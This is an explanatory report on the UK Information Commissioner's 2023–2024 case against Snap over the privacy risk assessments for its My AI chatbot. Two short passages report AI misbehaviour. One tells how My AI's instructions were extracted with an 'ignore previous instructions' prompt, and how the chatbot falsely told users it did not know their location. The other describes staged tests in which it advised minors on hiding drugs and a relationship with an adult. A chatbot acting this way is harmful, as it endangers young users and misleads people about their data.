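# The UK Information Commissioner's preliminary enforcement notice against Snap over My AI

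## My AI, the duty to assess risks, and the start of the inquiry (January to June 2023)

On 6 October 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, provisionally found that the American company Snap had launched a chatbot, My AI, without properly assessing the privacy risks to its users, especially those aged 13 to 17. The ICO proposed an order that would have stopped Snap from offering My AI in the UK until the company redid the assessment. Snap produced a new assessment, and on 21 May 2024 the ICO closed the case without an order, giving its reasons in its *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024).

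The ICO acted in the name of a single office-holder, the Information Commissioner, who in 2023 was John Edwards. A board-led body, the Information Commission, took over on 30 September 2026 with the same role and powers, as the UK's culture department (DCMS) announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

### How My AI handles a query

My AI is a chatbot that appears as a contact in Snapchat, a messaging app on which people exchange pictures and short texts. Papachristou (2023) reported at launch that Snap would pin My AI to the top of the app's chat tab and that the company suggested using it for gift ideas and dinner recipes. Snap made the part that users see, but the language model is GPT technology from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Snap's software sends text to the model and receives replies through an interface that is also open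 to other firms. In *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023), the ICO called My AI the first example of generative AI embedded in a major messaging platform in the UK, where Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in May 2023.

Snap's early risk assessments gave the example of a user who asks My AI where to find the best Mexican food in town. According to the ICO, Snap sends OpenAI that question along with a number of the user's earlier queries, an indication of whether the user's stated age is between 13 and 17, the user's city, and instructions that Snap has written for the chatbot. Snap says that it shares the city only if the user has allowed Snapchat to use the device's location, and that it does not send the precise location. By November 2023, Snap was also sending the name and personality that the user had chosen for My AI, and "Memories",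 which are short summaries of earlier conversations.

The ICO redacted the wording of Snap's instructions before it published the decision. Kahn and Robison (2023) had already reported in Fortune that one of them told My AI to act as a "kind, smart, and creative friend". A questioner had extracted it by telling the chatbot to ignore its previous instructions and then asking for their first lines. Kahn and Robison also reported that My AI was telling users it did not know their location when it had access to that information. Such an error matters to a regulator concerned with whether people understand what happens to their data.

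OpenAI's model processes the whole bundle and returns a reply, in this example a few local restaurants. Snap then checks the reply against a list of terms. If it finds a match, the user gets an error message instead. Queries on certain subjects, which the ICO also blacked out, trigger vetted information and self-help resources instead. If a user sends a picture, Snap scans it with moderation models and gives a generic response if they detect prohibited content.

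Snap also shares some My AI queries with Microsoft for advertising. An internal Snap model detects signs that the user may want to buy something, which Snap calls commercial intent. A question about where to eat could plausibly qualify. Snap then passes the query to Microsoft, its advertising processor (a company that handles data on Snap's behalf), together with the reply from OpenAI's model, the user's age band, an identifier for the user and technical details such as the IP address. Microsoft generates a matching advertisement, which Snap places within My AI's answer. Under its contract with Snap, Microsoft may not use the data to profile users or to follow them with advertisements later. The licence agreement for this service is dated 12 May 2023, about three weeks after Snap opened My AI to everyone.

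Snap keeps the conversations, except for voice notes, until the user deletes them or the account no longer exists. It keeps the technical data attached to each query for 180 days, or until the user deletes the account. It also extracts keywords from queries to help place advertisements in My AI and elsewhere in its service.

People can type whatever they like to My AI, so a conversation can contain much more revealing material than a search for food. Data protection law gives extra protection to special category data, which includes data on health, sex life, sexual orientation, ethnicity, religion and political views. Snap accepted that users might volunteer such data. Users may also write about friends and relatives who have never used the chatbot.

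### How many of the users were children

Snap gave the ICO its UK user figures on 9 May 2024, shortly before the decision. The published text omits the absolute numbers but keeps the percentages, which describe different groups.

| Group in the UK | Period | Share aged 13 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Average daily users of My AI, while only paying subscribers had it | 1 March to 18 April 2023 | about 35.5% |
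| Average daily active subscribers to Snapchat+, the paid version of the app | March 2023 | about 25.5% |
| Monthly users of My AI, in the month of its general release | April 2023 | about 13% |
| Daily users of Snapchat as a whole | as given in May 2024 | about 14.5% |

Teenagers made up a quarter of subscribers but more than a third of the subscribers who used My AI on an average day. This implies that a teenage subscriber was roughly 1.6 times as likely as an adult one to use the chatbot on a given day, if one ignores the small difference between the two periods. The fall to 13% after the general release is harder to interpret. The April figure counts everyone who used My AI during the month, while the earlier one counts daily users, so some of the drop may come from the change of measure. The 13% was also a share of a much larger total. In October 2023 the ICO spoke of "several million"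 UK users of My AI, and 13% of that is at least a few hundred thousand teenagers.

### The duty to assess risks

The UK GDPR is the UK's general law on personal data. The country kept it when it left the European Union, and it still carries its EU title, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It applies to "processing", which covers almost anything done with personal data, from collecting it to deleting it. The main duties fall on the "controller", the body that decides why and how the processing happens. Snap is the controller for My AI, and OpenAI and Microsoft act as its processors.

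Article 35 requires a controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it starts any processing likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. It highlights the use of new technologies as a reason to expect such a risk, and it always requires a DPIA for large-scale processing of special category data. In its guidance *When do we need to do a DPIA*, the ICO tells controllers to judge whether a risk is high by weighing likelihood and severity together, and to count non-material harm as well as physical and financial harm.

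Article 35(7) lists four things that every DPIA must contain. The ICO explained in the Snap case how it understands each of them:

- a systematic description of the processing and its purposes, which should cover what data the controller collects, how it uses and shares them, how long it keeps them, how many people they concern and what those people would expect;
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, including whether the controller could reach the same end by other reasonable means;
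- an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms, with the source of each risk, its likelihood and its severity;
- the measures that the controller plans to take against those risks, and the effect it expects each measure to have.

On the ICO's reading, "rights and freedoms" in the third item means the general rights that the European Convention on Human Rights protects, so an assessment of a chatbot has to cover harmful answers as well as leaked conversations.

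Article 35 governs the quality of an assessment, so a controller can comply with it even if the regulator disagrees with the assessment's conclusions. The ICO took its standard from a 2019 High Court judgment in a case against South Wales Police. The judges held that a controller must use reasonable judgement, based on reasonable enquiry, and that it fails if its approach is "clearly lacking" or has a basis that is "demonstrably false". That case concerned the parallel duty on law enforcement bodies, but the ICO applied the test to Snap because the two duties are similarly worded.

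Under Article 36, a controller must consult the Commissioner before it starts a project if its DPIA shows that the project would pose a high risk to people "in the absence of measures" to reduce that risk. The ICO applied this to Snap by looking at residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after the controller's own measures. This is narrower than the literal wording, which covers every project that would be dangerous without safeguards, however good the safeguards are. Snap's final assessment rated several risks to teenagers as high before its measures and as medium or low after them, and the ICO held that Snap did not have to consult.

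Once consulted, the Commissioner has up to eight weeks to give written advice if the plans appear to break the law, and can add six more weeks if the case is complex, according to the part of the UK GDPR headed *Data protection impact assessment and prior consultation*. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the most recent reform of UK data protection law, did not change the duties to assess and consult. The ICO's summary, *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025), lists no amendment to either duty, though it lists a new explicit duty on online services to take children's needs into account.

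### The steps towards an order

The regulator usually asks for information informally first and can issue an information notice if that fails. The law firm Ropes & Gray described this notice in *ICO draft statutory guidance on regulatory action* (2020) as a formal request under section 142 of the Data Protection Act 2018.

If the evidence then points to a breach that the company should put right, the regulator sends a preliminary enforcement notice. The notice sets out provisional findings and a proposed order, and is not binding. The company can answer with "representations", meaning written arguments and sometimes a hearing. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, quoting a later ICO draft on enforcement, a company generally gets 21 days to respond. In that draft, the ICO also said it would consider whether a requirement would effectively cure the breach and be reasonable and proportionate.

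The ICO can issue an enforcement notice only after that. The notice is a binding order to do something or to stop doing it, with reasons, a deadline and a right of appeal. Fines have a separate procedure with its own preliminary step, a "notice of intent", as the chapter headings of the draft *Data Protection Enforcement Procedural Guidance* (2025) show. The ICO's case against Snap went as far as the representations.

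### From the launch to the investigation

Snap first considered adding generative AI to Snapchat in January 2023. Its first assessment of My AI (the First DPIA) is dated Friday 24 February. Snap released the chatbot on Monday 27 February to Snapchat+ subscribers, on whom it sometimes tests new features before a wider release. The weekend between the two dates left hardly any time for a consultation under Article 36.

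Outsiders began to test the chatbot within days. The Irish Times, in *A chatbot that can advise teenagers how to hide pot* (2023), described two of these tests. Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post posed as a 15-year-old planning a party, and My AI explained how to hide the smell of cannabis and alcohol. Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old planning a first sexual experience with a 31-year-old. The chatbot gave advice about safe sex and feeling ready, then suggested ways to make the occasion romantic. Dazed's *Snapchat virtual friend My AI is a Black Mirror episode* dates both tests to March and adds that My AI responded to news of the relationship with "That's great news!"

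Each test was a single conversation that adults staged to probe the chatbot's limits, so the tests cannot show how often real teenagers received such answers. But the risk was easy to find within weeks of the launch, which is relevant to a duty to look for risks beforehand, although the ICO did not cite either test in its decision.

Snap made the first approach to the regulator. On 17 March, almost three weeks after the launch, it asked the ICO for a meeting and put My AI on the draft agenda. Before the two sides met, the ICO published general advice for the whole industry. In a blog post of 3 April, *Generative AI* (2023), it put eight questions to anyone developing or using the technology with personal data:

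1. What is your lawful basis for the processing?
2. Are you a controller, a joint controller or a processor?
3. Have you prepared a DPIA?
4. How will you tell people what you do with their data?
5. How will you guard against security risks?
6. How will you limit the processing to what is necessary?
7. How will you respond when people ask to see, correct or erase their data?
8. Will you use the technology to make decisions without human involvement?

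Under the third question, the ICO reminded companies to do the DPIA before the processing starts and to keep it up to date afterwards. It also wrote that it would ask organisations these questions.

Snap dated its Second DPIA 13 April and opened My AI to all UK users on 19 April. The meeting took place the next day, when subscribers had been using the chatbot for almost two months. The ICO might have wanted to discuss the wider release before it happened.

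According to the ICO's later account, it informally asked Snap for answers to the eight questions on the day of the meeting, and for the DPIA on 17 May. Snap declined to provide the DPIA, calling it a "live document" that it was still updating as it learned from the launch. It preferred to answer the blog questions first and see whether that gave the ICO enough assurance. A DPIA is supposed to change as a product changes, but the law required Snap to have a finished assessment before the launch, and later revisions did not prevent Snap from showing the ICO the version that had existed on 27 February.

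The ICO responded on 19 May with an information notice requiring Snap to provide every version of the DPIA. Snap's Third DPIA is dated the same day. On 26 May, Snap provided only the Fourth DPIA, which was dated that day. It provided the three earlier versions, partly redacted, on 31 May after another request.

On 2 June the ICO told Snap that the notice required complete copies, as well as the internal documents listed in each DPIA under the heading "Resources". Snap later said that these documents, which it called "Quips" internally, contained its detailed privacy and risk assessments. At the time, it said it had redacted links to internal resources because disclosing them widely could endanger the company's data, and that it had recently had such a problem with a submission to a different regulator. It also said it did not think the missing parts were material to the ICO's inquiry. After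 more emails, Snap supplied complete copies of all four DPIAs on 5 June, nineteen days after the ICO had first asked to see the assessment.

Ten days later the ICO issued a public warning, *Don't be blind to AI risks in rush to see opportunity* (2023). Stephen Almond, its executive director of regulatory risk, was to tell a technology conference in London that the ICO would check whether businesses had "tackled privacy risks before introducing generative AI", and that there could be "no excuse" for ignoring risks to people's rights before a rollout. Almond also argued that chatbots built on the same underlying model can raise different questions, as one for a cinema and one for a sexual health clinic would. The announcement did not name Snap. By then the ICO had Snap's four assessments in full.

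On 23 June 2023 the ICO wrote to Snap to say that it was investigating whether the launch had infringed Articles 35 and 36. It sent a second information notice with the letter and used it to demand documents on how Snap had come to introduce My AI and how it had assessed the risks, including specified papers from the "Resources" lists. The ICO later published extracts from the risk tables in Snap's DPIAs and presented them as evidence of why it had opened the case.

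## The preliminary notice of October 2023: the alleged failures and the proposed order

The ICO issued the preliminary notice on 6 October 2023, fifteen weeks after opening its investigation. It addressed the notice to Snap Inc. in California and its British subsidiary, Snap Group Limited, because it provisionally regarded both as controllers. The subsidiary's 2021 annual report gave advertising as its main source of revenue, which the ICO took as a sign that the subsidiary was actively involved in selling advertisements on Snapchat. The ICO later treated Snap Inc. as the only controller.

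The ICO alleged that Snap had breached the UK GDPR by launching My AI without a DPIA that met the requirements of Article 35, and by not consulting the Commissioner as Article 36 requires. Both allegations concerned what Snap did before it started to process people's data. The ICO did not allege that Snap later misused the data, or that My AI had harmed a particular child.

### The public record of the notice

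The ICO announced the notice in a press release but did not publish the text. On 20 October someone requested a full copy under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. The ICO (2023) refused six days later, relying on an exemption for information whose release would be likely to prejudice a regulator's work. It argued that disclosure would discourage its continuing discussions with Snap, make other companies less willing to talk to it in future, and expose provisional findings to misinterpretation. It accepted that the public had an understandable interest in its view of Snap's compliance, but gave more weight to the confidence of the organisations it deals with.

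Those reasons became much weaker when the investigation ended, but the ICO does not appear to have released the notice. It published its final decision instead, on its page *Other decisions* (2024). There the ICO restated its provisional findings and cited the paragraph of the notice where each one appeared. The notice had at least 87 paragraphs and an annex containing the proposed order. The decision is a good guide to what the ICO alleged but a poorer one to how much evidence it offered for each allegation, because the ICO wrote this summary after Snap had responded and the case had developed further.

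### The gaps in the first four DPIAs

Snap listed the risks of My AI in tables and gave each a short rating for likelihood, severity and overall level, without explaining how it had arrived at the ratings. The ICO later called this assessment "cursory" and provisionally found fault with it under each of the four requirements of Article 35(7).

The ICO first alleged that Snap's description of the processing did not adequately explain how it used personal data, or OpenAI's technology, to show advertisements. Nor had Snap explained how it used what it learned from people's queries to personalise the service and target advertisements, in My AI and elsewhere on Snapchat. The DPIAs did not make clear which categories of data were used for advertising or how long Snap kept each category. In the ICO's view, Snap could not assess the risks of My AI without considering retention periods. The longer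 Snap keeps conversations, the more a security breach can expose. Snap's contract with Microsoft for advertisements in My AI dates from 12 May 2023, which may excuse some of the omissions in the February and April versions, but not those in the two versions Snap wrote later in May.

Snap had also failed to describe the amount, types and sensitivity of the data it would process. It knew that users would volunteer special category data, but it had not clearly set out which types it was likely to receive or whether it shared them with its advertising partners. The ICO cited a daily log of problems with My AI's responses from April to June 2023 as evidence that the chatbot was handling data on ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Snap was therefore collecting examples of such data while it was writing the Third and Fourth DPIAs. Snap also gave no user numbers. It wrote in the Fourth DPIA that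 its data science team had the latest figures, but the ICO later noted that they did not appear in any of the documents that DPIA referred to.

A description should also cover the context of the processing, which under the ICO's guidance includes public concerns about a technology and people's expectations about their data. The ICO provisionally found that Snap had not considered the public debate on generative AI or what users expected to happen to their location data. It directed Snap to a Financial Times article about unreliable answers, over-reliance on them, employment and copyright. It also cited a warning from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence body, that language models could make criminals more capable. Unreliable answers and over-reliance matter for a chatbot that teenagers use, but this part of the complaint looks weak where it cites employment and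 copyright, which have little to do with how Snap handles their messages.

On necessity and proportionality, the ICO objected that Snap had treated My AI too much like a search engine. The ICO alleged that Snap had not considered how the processing differed from that of Snapchat's own "Search" function and other online services that answer queries, or how the difference might affect what people disclose. A person looking for a clinic may type two words into a search box, but may describe their situation to a chatbot in detail over several messages. An internal update on generative AI from April 2023, which the ICO quoted in its decision, used the phrase "AI best friend" for the product. Snap could still have concluded, after considering these differences, that the processing was proportionate.

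The ICO then named three risks that Snap had not assessed. The first was the targeting of users aged 13 to 17 with advertisements. The second was the large-scale processing of special category data. Snap acknowledged that it would receive such data but did not explore how this could harm the people concerned. This omission is hard to defend, because the law always requires a DPIA for large-scale processing of such data. The ICO also thought Snap had overlooked the risk that users, particularly teenagers, would not understand how and why it processed their data, given how new and complex the technology was. According to Computing's *ICO raps Snap over AI chatbot privacy*, Snap did tell users that it would use content shared with My AI, including location data, to provide relevant responses. But a company can publish such a statement without considering whether a 13-year-old will understand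 it, and the ICO regards the resulting loss of control over personal data as a harm in itself.

Finally, Article 35(7) requires measures to address the risks, and the ICO found that some of Snap's were inaccurate or did not address the risk in question. One such risk was that somebody might track the content of conversations, deliberately or by accident. Snap claimed in all four DPIAs that it had virtually eliminated this risk through its policies on data minimisation (collecting no more data than necessary) and purpose limitation (using data only for the stated purpose). It did not explain what the policies contained or how they reduced the risk.

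### A high risk to teenagers, marked "accepted"

The entry for users aged 13 to 17 was the most damaging part of the DPIAs, and it led to the allegation under Article 36 as well. Snap repeated the same ratings in all four versions:

| Stage of the assessment | Snap's entry for users aged 13 to 17 |
|---|---|
| Nature of the risk | The risks to users in general, "compounded" |
| Likelihood of harm | Probable |
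| Severity of harm | Significant |
| Overall risk before measures | High |
| Measures specific to children | None in the First and Second DPIAs |
| Residual risk | High |
| Outcome | Accepted |

A DPIA should identify a risk, set out measures against it, and then rate the risk again with those measures taken into account. Snap wrote that teenagers faced a greater risk than adults, but it named no extra measure to protect them in the First and Second DPIAs, which it completed before the February launch and the general release in April. The ICO found the omission particularly notable because so many Snapchat users were in this age group, including about a quarter of the subscribers who received My AI first.

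"Accepted" in a risk table means that the company will go ahead despite the risk. When the residual risk is high, Article 36 requires the company to consult the Commissioner first. Judging by the First DPIA, Snap had concluded on Friday 24 February that My AI would pose a high risk to teenagers even with its safeguards. It launched the chatbot the following Monday without consulting the Commissioner. It recorded the same conclusion on 13 April and opened My AI to everyone six days later, again without consulting.

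Snap later said that "high" was a recording error for "medium", and the ICO accepted this. In October 2023, however, the ICO had four documents that all had the rating "high". The correction helps Snap with the allegation that it failed to consult, because it had no duty to do so if the true rating was medium. It helps less with the other allegation, because Snap would still have misstated its own conclusion about its most vulnerable users four times in the document meant to record it.

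The ICO alleged that Snap had not identified measures to protect teenagers in its DPIAs and weighed them against the risk before the two releases. My AI could still have had some protection for teenagers. As Snap told the ICO in July 2023, it gave OpenAI the user's age band, which a chatbot can use to adjust its answers.

### The warning that Snap removed from the pop-up

In the first three DPIAs, Snap wrote that one of its protective measures was a warning to users not to share confidential or sensitive information, given in the just-in-time notice (the pop-up that people see before they first use My AI). In the Fourth DPIA, dated 26 May, Snap wrote that the pop-up now called My AI "an experimental chatbot" and that the instruction about sensitive information was instead on a support page.

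The ICO objected that Snap had removed the instruction from the pop-up without giving a reason, despite evidence that users were sharing special category data. The warning still appeared in Snap's description of My AI in October, as quoted in The Stack's news report *ICO slaps Snap over AI chat*. But every new user sees the pop-up, while few teenagers are likely to read a support page before they start typing. Snap was free to replace one safeguard with another, but it should have recorded why it did so and how the change would affect the risk, especially since it had relied on the warning in three successive assessments.

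### The proposed order

The ICO proposed to order Snap to stop using UK users' personal data for anything to do with My AI. The order would have remained in force until:

- Snap had carried out a revised DPIA;
- Snap had provided it to the Commissioner;
- the Commissioner had confirmed in writing that it complied with Article 35.

My AI cannot answer a message without processing it, so users in the UK would have lost the chatbot and kept the rest of Snapchat. Read literally, the order might also have covered conversations that Snap already held, because storage counts as processing. In its press release, the ICO mentioned only the suspension of the chatbot.

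The *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018) gives the Commissioner the power to ban processing entirely or for a particular purpose. For a breach of Article 35, though, an enforcement notice may impose only what the Commissioner considers appropriate to remedy the failure. Snap's alleged failure was an inadequate assessment, which an adequate one would have cured, so the ICO proposed a suspension rather than a permanent ban. According to the ICO's later description, the order would not have required Snap to change the chatbot itself. But Snap could not have brought My AI back until the ICO had read and approved the new DPIA, so it would have lost control of the timetable.

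Even a final order would probably not have forced Snap to switch off My AI at once. Under the Act, a company does not normally have to comply until the time for an appeal has run out or, if it appeals, until the appeal is decided. The Commissioner can require compliance sooner by giving reasons why the matter is urgent, but must still allow at least 24 hours. Before making any order, the Commissioner had to consider whether the failure had caused or was likely to cause anyone damage or distress. In the meantime, Snap could keep My AI running and had until 27 October to prepare its arguments, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft's commentary *ICO Preliminary Enforcement Notice Against Snap* (Kowalski and Hardy, 2023).

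### The talk of fines

Several commentators wrote that Snap might have to pay a large fine. *UK investigates Snapchat AI chatbot over privacy risks*, a news item from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, mentioned a "multi-million pound fine" as a possible result of the notice. Griffiths, in *ICO issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap over AI Chatbot*, a post on the law firm Burges Salmon's website, also mentioned a fine of millions of pounds. The post attributed 21 million monthly UK users to My AI, but that was the figure for Snapchat as a whole. Kowalski and Hardy put the maximum fine at £17.5 million or 4% of Snap's annual global turnover, whichever was higher.

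The ICO had not proposed a fine. An enforcement notice imposes no fine on a company that complies with it. To fine Snap for the alleged breaches, the ICO would have had to send a separate notice of intent, and it did not announce one. It could have sent one later, since a single investigation can lead to both an order and a fine, as the ICO noted in its 2025 draft on enforcement procedure.

£17.5 million was also too high for these breaches. The ICO's *Data Protection Fining Guidance* sets out two statutory ceilings. For a breach of Article 35 or 36, the maximum fine is £8.7 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for any group with a turnover above £435 million. The higher ceiling, which Kowalski and Hardy quoted, would have applied if the ICO had made a final order and Snap had disobeyed it.

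### Edwards' statements and Snap's response

In the ICO's press release, Information Commissioner John Edwards said the provisional findings suggested "a worrying failure by Snap" to examine properly, ahead of the launch, how the chatbot could endanger the privacy of the people using it, including children. Addressing the industry as much as Snap, he added that the ICO had been clear about the need to consider the risks of AI alongside its benefits, and that the notice showed "we will take action in order to protect UK consumers' privacy rights".

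In the same press release, the ICO warned readers not to conclude that Snap had broken the law or that a final order would follow. The Independent's article, *UK data watchdog issues Snapchat enforcement notice over AI chatbot* (Saker-Clark, 2023), also reported that the findings were provisional, but its headline left out the word "preliminary" and so described a binding order that did not exist.

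Snap replied that it was closely reviewing the provisional decision and shared the ICO's commitment to privacy. It said that My AI had been through "a robust legal and privacy review process" before its public release, and that it would work with the ICO to make the regulator comfortable with its risk assessment procedures. In remarks to The Stack that it did not want attributed to its spokesperson, Snap added that it had built moderation on top of OpenAI's technology, that My AI took account of a user's age group, and that parents could use Snapchat's Family Center to see whether their teenagers had talked to the chatbot in the past seven days. These safeguards were relevant, but they did not answer the allegation that Snap had failed to assess the risks properly before the launch.

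The Stack thought Snap would find the announcement frustrating, since the ICO had accused the company of a worrying failure while telling everyone to draw no conclusion. Under its *Communicating our Regulatory and Enforcement Activity Policy* (2019), the ICO does not routinely publicise preliminary notices, but it allows exceptions, including when there is an overriding public interest or when publicity would better protect the public from a threat. Any announcement must make clear that the notice is provisional. In its press release, the ICO made this clear but did not say which exception applied.

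A case for publicity is easy to make. Several million people in the UK were using My AI, many of them teenagers, and they or their parents might have wanted to know about the regulator's doubts before the investigation ended. Under the policy, publicity is also more justified when an issue is new or an announcement is likely to deter others. Kowalski and Hardy described the notice as the ICO's first action on generative AI, and other companies were adding chatbots to their products at the time. When the case closed, the ICO (2024) quoted its executive director Stephen Almond as saying that the investigation should be a "warning shot for industry". In an earlier ICO blog post, *Providing certainty on how we enforce the laws we regulate*, Eckersley (2022) quoted Edwards as saying that the public is entitled to know when the regulator has held an organisation to account, an argument that fits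 a completed case better than a provisional one.

The policy also lists reasons for restraint, including that an investigation "may come to nothing". The ICO could have told the public about the notice, and warned other companies, without having the Commissioner call Snap's conduct worrying. It also refused to release the notice's text. The ICO argued on 26 October that people might misinterpret the provisional findings and that disclosure could damage its discussions with Snap, but its press release, which quoted the Commissioner's severe criticism, carried both risks too. For the next eight months, the public had the Commissioner's judgement of Snap without the detailed findings behind it.

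## Snap's reply, the new assessment and the decision to issue no order (November 2023 to June 2024)

Snap disputed parts of the preliminary notice while writing the new DPIA that the proposed order would have required. The ICO received Snap's written representations on 3 November 2023 and the Fifth DPIA, which replaced all four earlier versions, on 22 November. On 11 December Snap added a "skeleton argument", an outline of its main points for an oral hearing. Snap had missed the deadline for written arguments, but the ICO considered the document anyway. Snap's executives and lawyers attended the hearing at the ICO's offices on 14 December. The data protection lawyer Ruth Boardman described such hearings as "somewhat unusual" in *ICO's Snap My AI decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs*.

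Snap then put the warning against sharing sensitive information back in the just-in-time notice. It released the new version on Apple devices on 18 December and on Android on 22 December. The ICO sent further questions in January 2024, and in February Snap reported more changes to its privacy policy, the pop-up, its parental controls and the Fifth DPIA. Stephen Almond signed the decision on 21 May. The ICO announced the outcome the same day in *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024) and published its reasons on 19 June.

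Snap also argued that its British subsidiary was not a controller, because the subsidiary only resells Snapchat to users in the UK and plays no part in My AI's advertising, which comes through processors such as Microsoft. In July 2023 Snap had given the ICO a list of the executives and teams involved in deciding to introduce My AI, and all of them belonged to Snap Inc., the American company. The ICO concluded that Snap Inc. was the sole controller.

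The UK GDPR applied to My AI because it covers foreign companies that process data in the context of a UK establishment. The ICO held that either Snap's London office or its subsidiary was enough to meet this condition. Snap accepted that the law also applied because it offers a service to people in the UK.

### What the Fifth DPIA added

The Fifth DPIA described, step by step, how Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft handle a message. It dealt separately with text questions, pictures answered with text and pictures answered with pictures. It explained how Snap's own models sort queries, how Snap turns a picture into a text description and how it assembles the prompt for OpenAI's model. It also listed how long Snap and its processors keep each category of data.

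Snap said that employees must apply individually for permission to read conversations with My AI, and that administrators from both the privacy and engineering teams must approve each request. Snap logs the access, and the permission expires automatically after a short time. Snap had earlier relied on policies it did not explain, but it now gave specific safeguards, which also included a way for users to delete their data and a rule that keeps "certain sensitive topics" out of long-term storage.

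Snap now considered whether people tell a chatbot more than they tell a search engine, and concluded that users would "if anything" be "more tentative" with My AI. The ICO made no finding on whether this was right. Snap's conclusion seems to conflict with another part of the same DPIA, which said that teenagers may be more inclined to overshare. The two statements could both be true if the first described users in general and the second compared teenagers with adults. But teenagers made up a substantial share of My AI's users, so they would be a large exception to the first statement.

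Snap then named seven risks:

- My AI may give biased, inappropriate, harmful or misleading answers.
- Users may share special category data or data about criminal offences, which would make a leak or misuse more harmful.
- Somebody may access or use conversations without authorisation.
- Teenagers may overshare, or rely too heavily on My AI for emotional support, answers and entertainment, and become isolated or lonely.
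- Users without a subscription, who cannot remove My AI from the top of their chat list, may wrongly assume that it processes their data even if they never write to it.
- A user's city, combined with the content of their queries, may help to identify them and expose them to physical harm.
- My AI may process data about people who never chose to interact with it.

The Fifth DPIA also covered loneliness and physical danger, which were not among the risks that the ICO, in its preliminary notice, had accused Snap of overlooking.

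For each risk, Snap described the source, rated the likelihood and severity with reasons, and combined the two ratings into an overall level using a matrix from the ICO's guidance. It then explained how its measures changed the risk and rated the remaining risk. Unlike any earlier version, the assessment also discussed measures that Snap had considered and rejected. The ICO took this as evidence of the extent of Snap's analysis. In a separate part, Snap reviewed the risks to users aged 13 to 17 against each of the 15 standards in the ICO's children's code, a code of practice for online services that children are likely to use.

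### The ratings

The ICO reported four of Snap's new ratings in full:

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Overall level before measures | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers do not understand how My AI uses their data | Probable | Significant | High | Low |
| Teenagers see age-inappropriate content, including advertisements | Probable | Significant | High | Medium |
| Excessive or unsafe profiling harms vulnerable teenagers | Remote | Significant | Medium | Low |
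| Users share special category data | Probable | Significant | Medium | Medium |

Snap rated the risk from special category data as probable and significant, and gave it an overall level of "medium". The same two ratings produced a "high" for teenagers' understanding and for age-inappropriate content, although a matrix should give the same result for the same inputs. The ICO had criticised Snap's earlier ratings for their lack of explanation, but it did not comment on this difference.

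For special category data, Snap may have used "probable" to describe the likelihood of an event rather than the likelihood of harm, as in other entries. According to the ICO, Snap concluded that it would probably process such data, which is a much weaker claim than that the processing would probably harm someone. This might explain the lower level. The discrepancy did not affect the duty to consult, since the residual risk was medium. But by Snap's own ratings, the restored warning and other safeguards did not lower this risk by even one level.

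The largest reduction in a risk rating, from high to low, was for teenagers' understanding of how My AI uses their data. Snap justified the reduction by relying on clearer information for them. In its decision, the ICO cited no test of whether 13-year-olds understood the new pop-up, so the low rating was a prediction.

Snap rated the likelihood of harm from profiling as remote because neither it nor Microsoft profiles users to deliver advertisements within My AI. But Snap also uses keywords from My AI queries to place advertisements elsewhere in Snapchat, which this reason does not cover. The ICO did not address this gap when it discussed the rating.

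### The measures for teenagers

In the Fifth DPIA, Snap listed several measures specific to teenagers:

- Snap assigns each user an age band, based on the lower of the age they gave and the age Snap has inferred. OpenAI's model receives the band with an instruction to respond suitably on subjects such as alcohol.
- Snap designed the pop-up for teenagers to understand, and it tells them to speak to an adult if they are unsure about an answer.
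- Parents can see in Snapchat's Family Center whether their teenager is using My AI.
- My AI refuses to write essays, which Snap intended as a protection against plagiarism and against teenagers failing to develop research skills.

By February 2024, parents could also turn My AI off on a teenager's account through Family Center.

The age bands and Family Center already existed when the ICO issued the preliminary notice, so Snap mostly documented them more fully. The investigation also led Snap to change the product by adding the parental switch and the new pop-up.

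The ICO found the DPIA compliant from 22 November, although users went without the warning in the pop-up until Snap restored it almost four weeks later. Article 35 requires a controller to set out the measures "envisaged", so a DPIA can rely on a safeguard that is still in preparation.

### Why the ICO dropped the allegation under Article 36

Snap said that it had recorded the "high" residual risk to teenagers by mistake, so it had never had a duty to consult the Commissioner. A senior executive supported this in a signed witness statement that included a formal declaration of its truth. According to the executive, Snap decided in a series of meetings from 22 to 24 February 2023 that its measures had dealt with every high risk, including those to children. The executive said that the team should have recorded the risk to children as medium, but wrote "high" in the First DPIA and repeated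 the error in the next three versions "without anyone in the team noticing".

The ICO noted some inconsistency in what Snap had told it about the mistake and about its DPIA process. Snap had called that process "careful, thorough and rigorous", yet nobody had caught an important error in four successive versions. The ICO nevertheless accepted that Snap had judged the residual risk to be medium at the time. It said it had carefully considered Snap's representations, including the witness statement, but gave little explanation of why it found them convincing. In its published reasons, it did not mention any minutes of the February meetings or other records from the time that supported the executive's account.

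The explanation is plausible, because a company that knew it was leaving a high risk in place would have had good reason not to record this four times and then launch without consulting the ICO. But Snap had named no extra measures for teenagers in the First DPIA, and the ICO did not explain what had reduced the risk to teenagers from high to medium.

The wording of Article 36 also poses a difficulty, because it applies where a DPIA "indicates" a high risk, and all four documents did so on their face. The ICO looked instead at what Snap had actually concluded. This avoids treating a clerical error as a breach, but it lets a company escape the duty by giving evidence, months later, that it meant something other than what it wrote. The regulator may have few ways to check such evidence.

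Lawyers mostly treated the episode as a lesson in checking documents. Boardman suggested an automatic check on any DPIA with a high residual risk. In *The Data Protection Impact Assessment takes centre stage*, Morgan, Kowalski and Burke (2024) recommended having a colleague, the data protection officer or a lawyer confirm the ratings.

### What the ICO decided about the launch

The ICO found that Snap had carried out a DPIA that complied with Article 35 "as of 22 November 2023". It made no express finding on whether the First DPIA, the only one that existed when Snap launched My AI, had complied. It called the earlier risk assessments "cursory", with "single-word, unexplained conclusions", which suggests that it still thought them inadequate. Yet it gave its reasons under the heading "Non-Infringement Findings". However, it did state expressly that Snap had not infringed Article 36.

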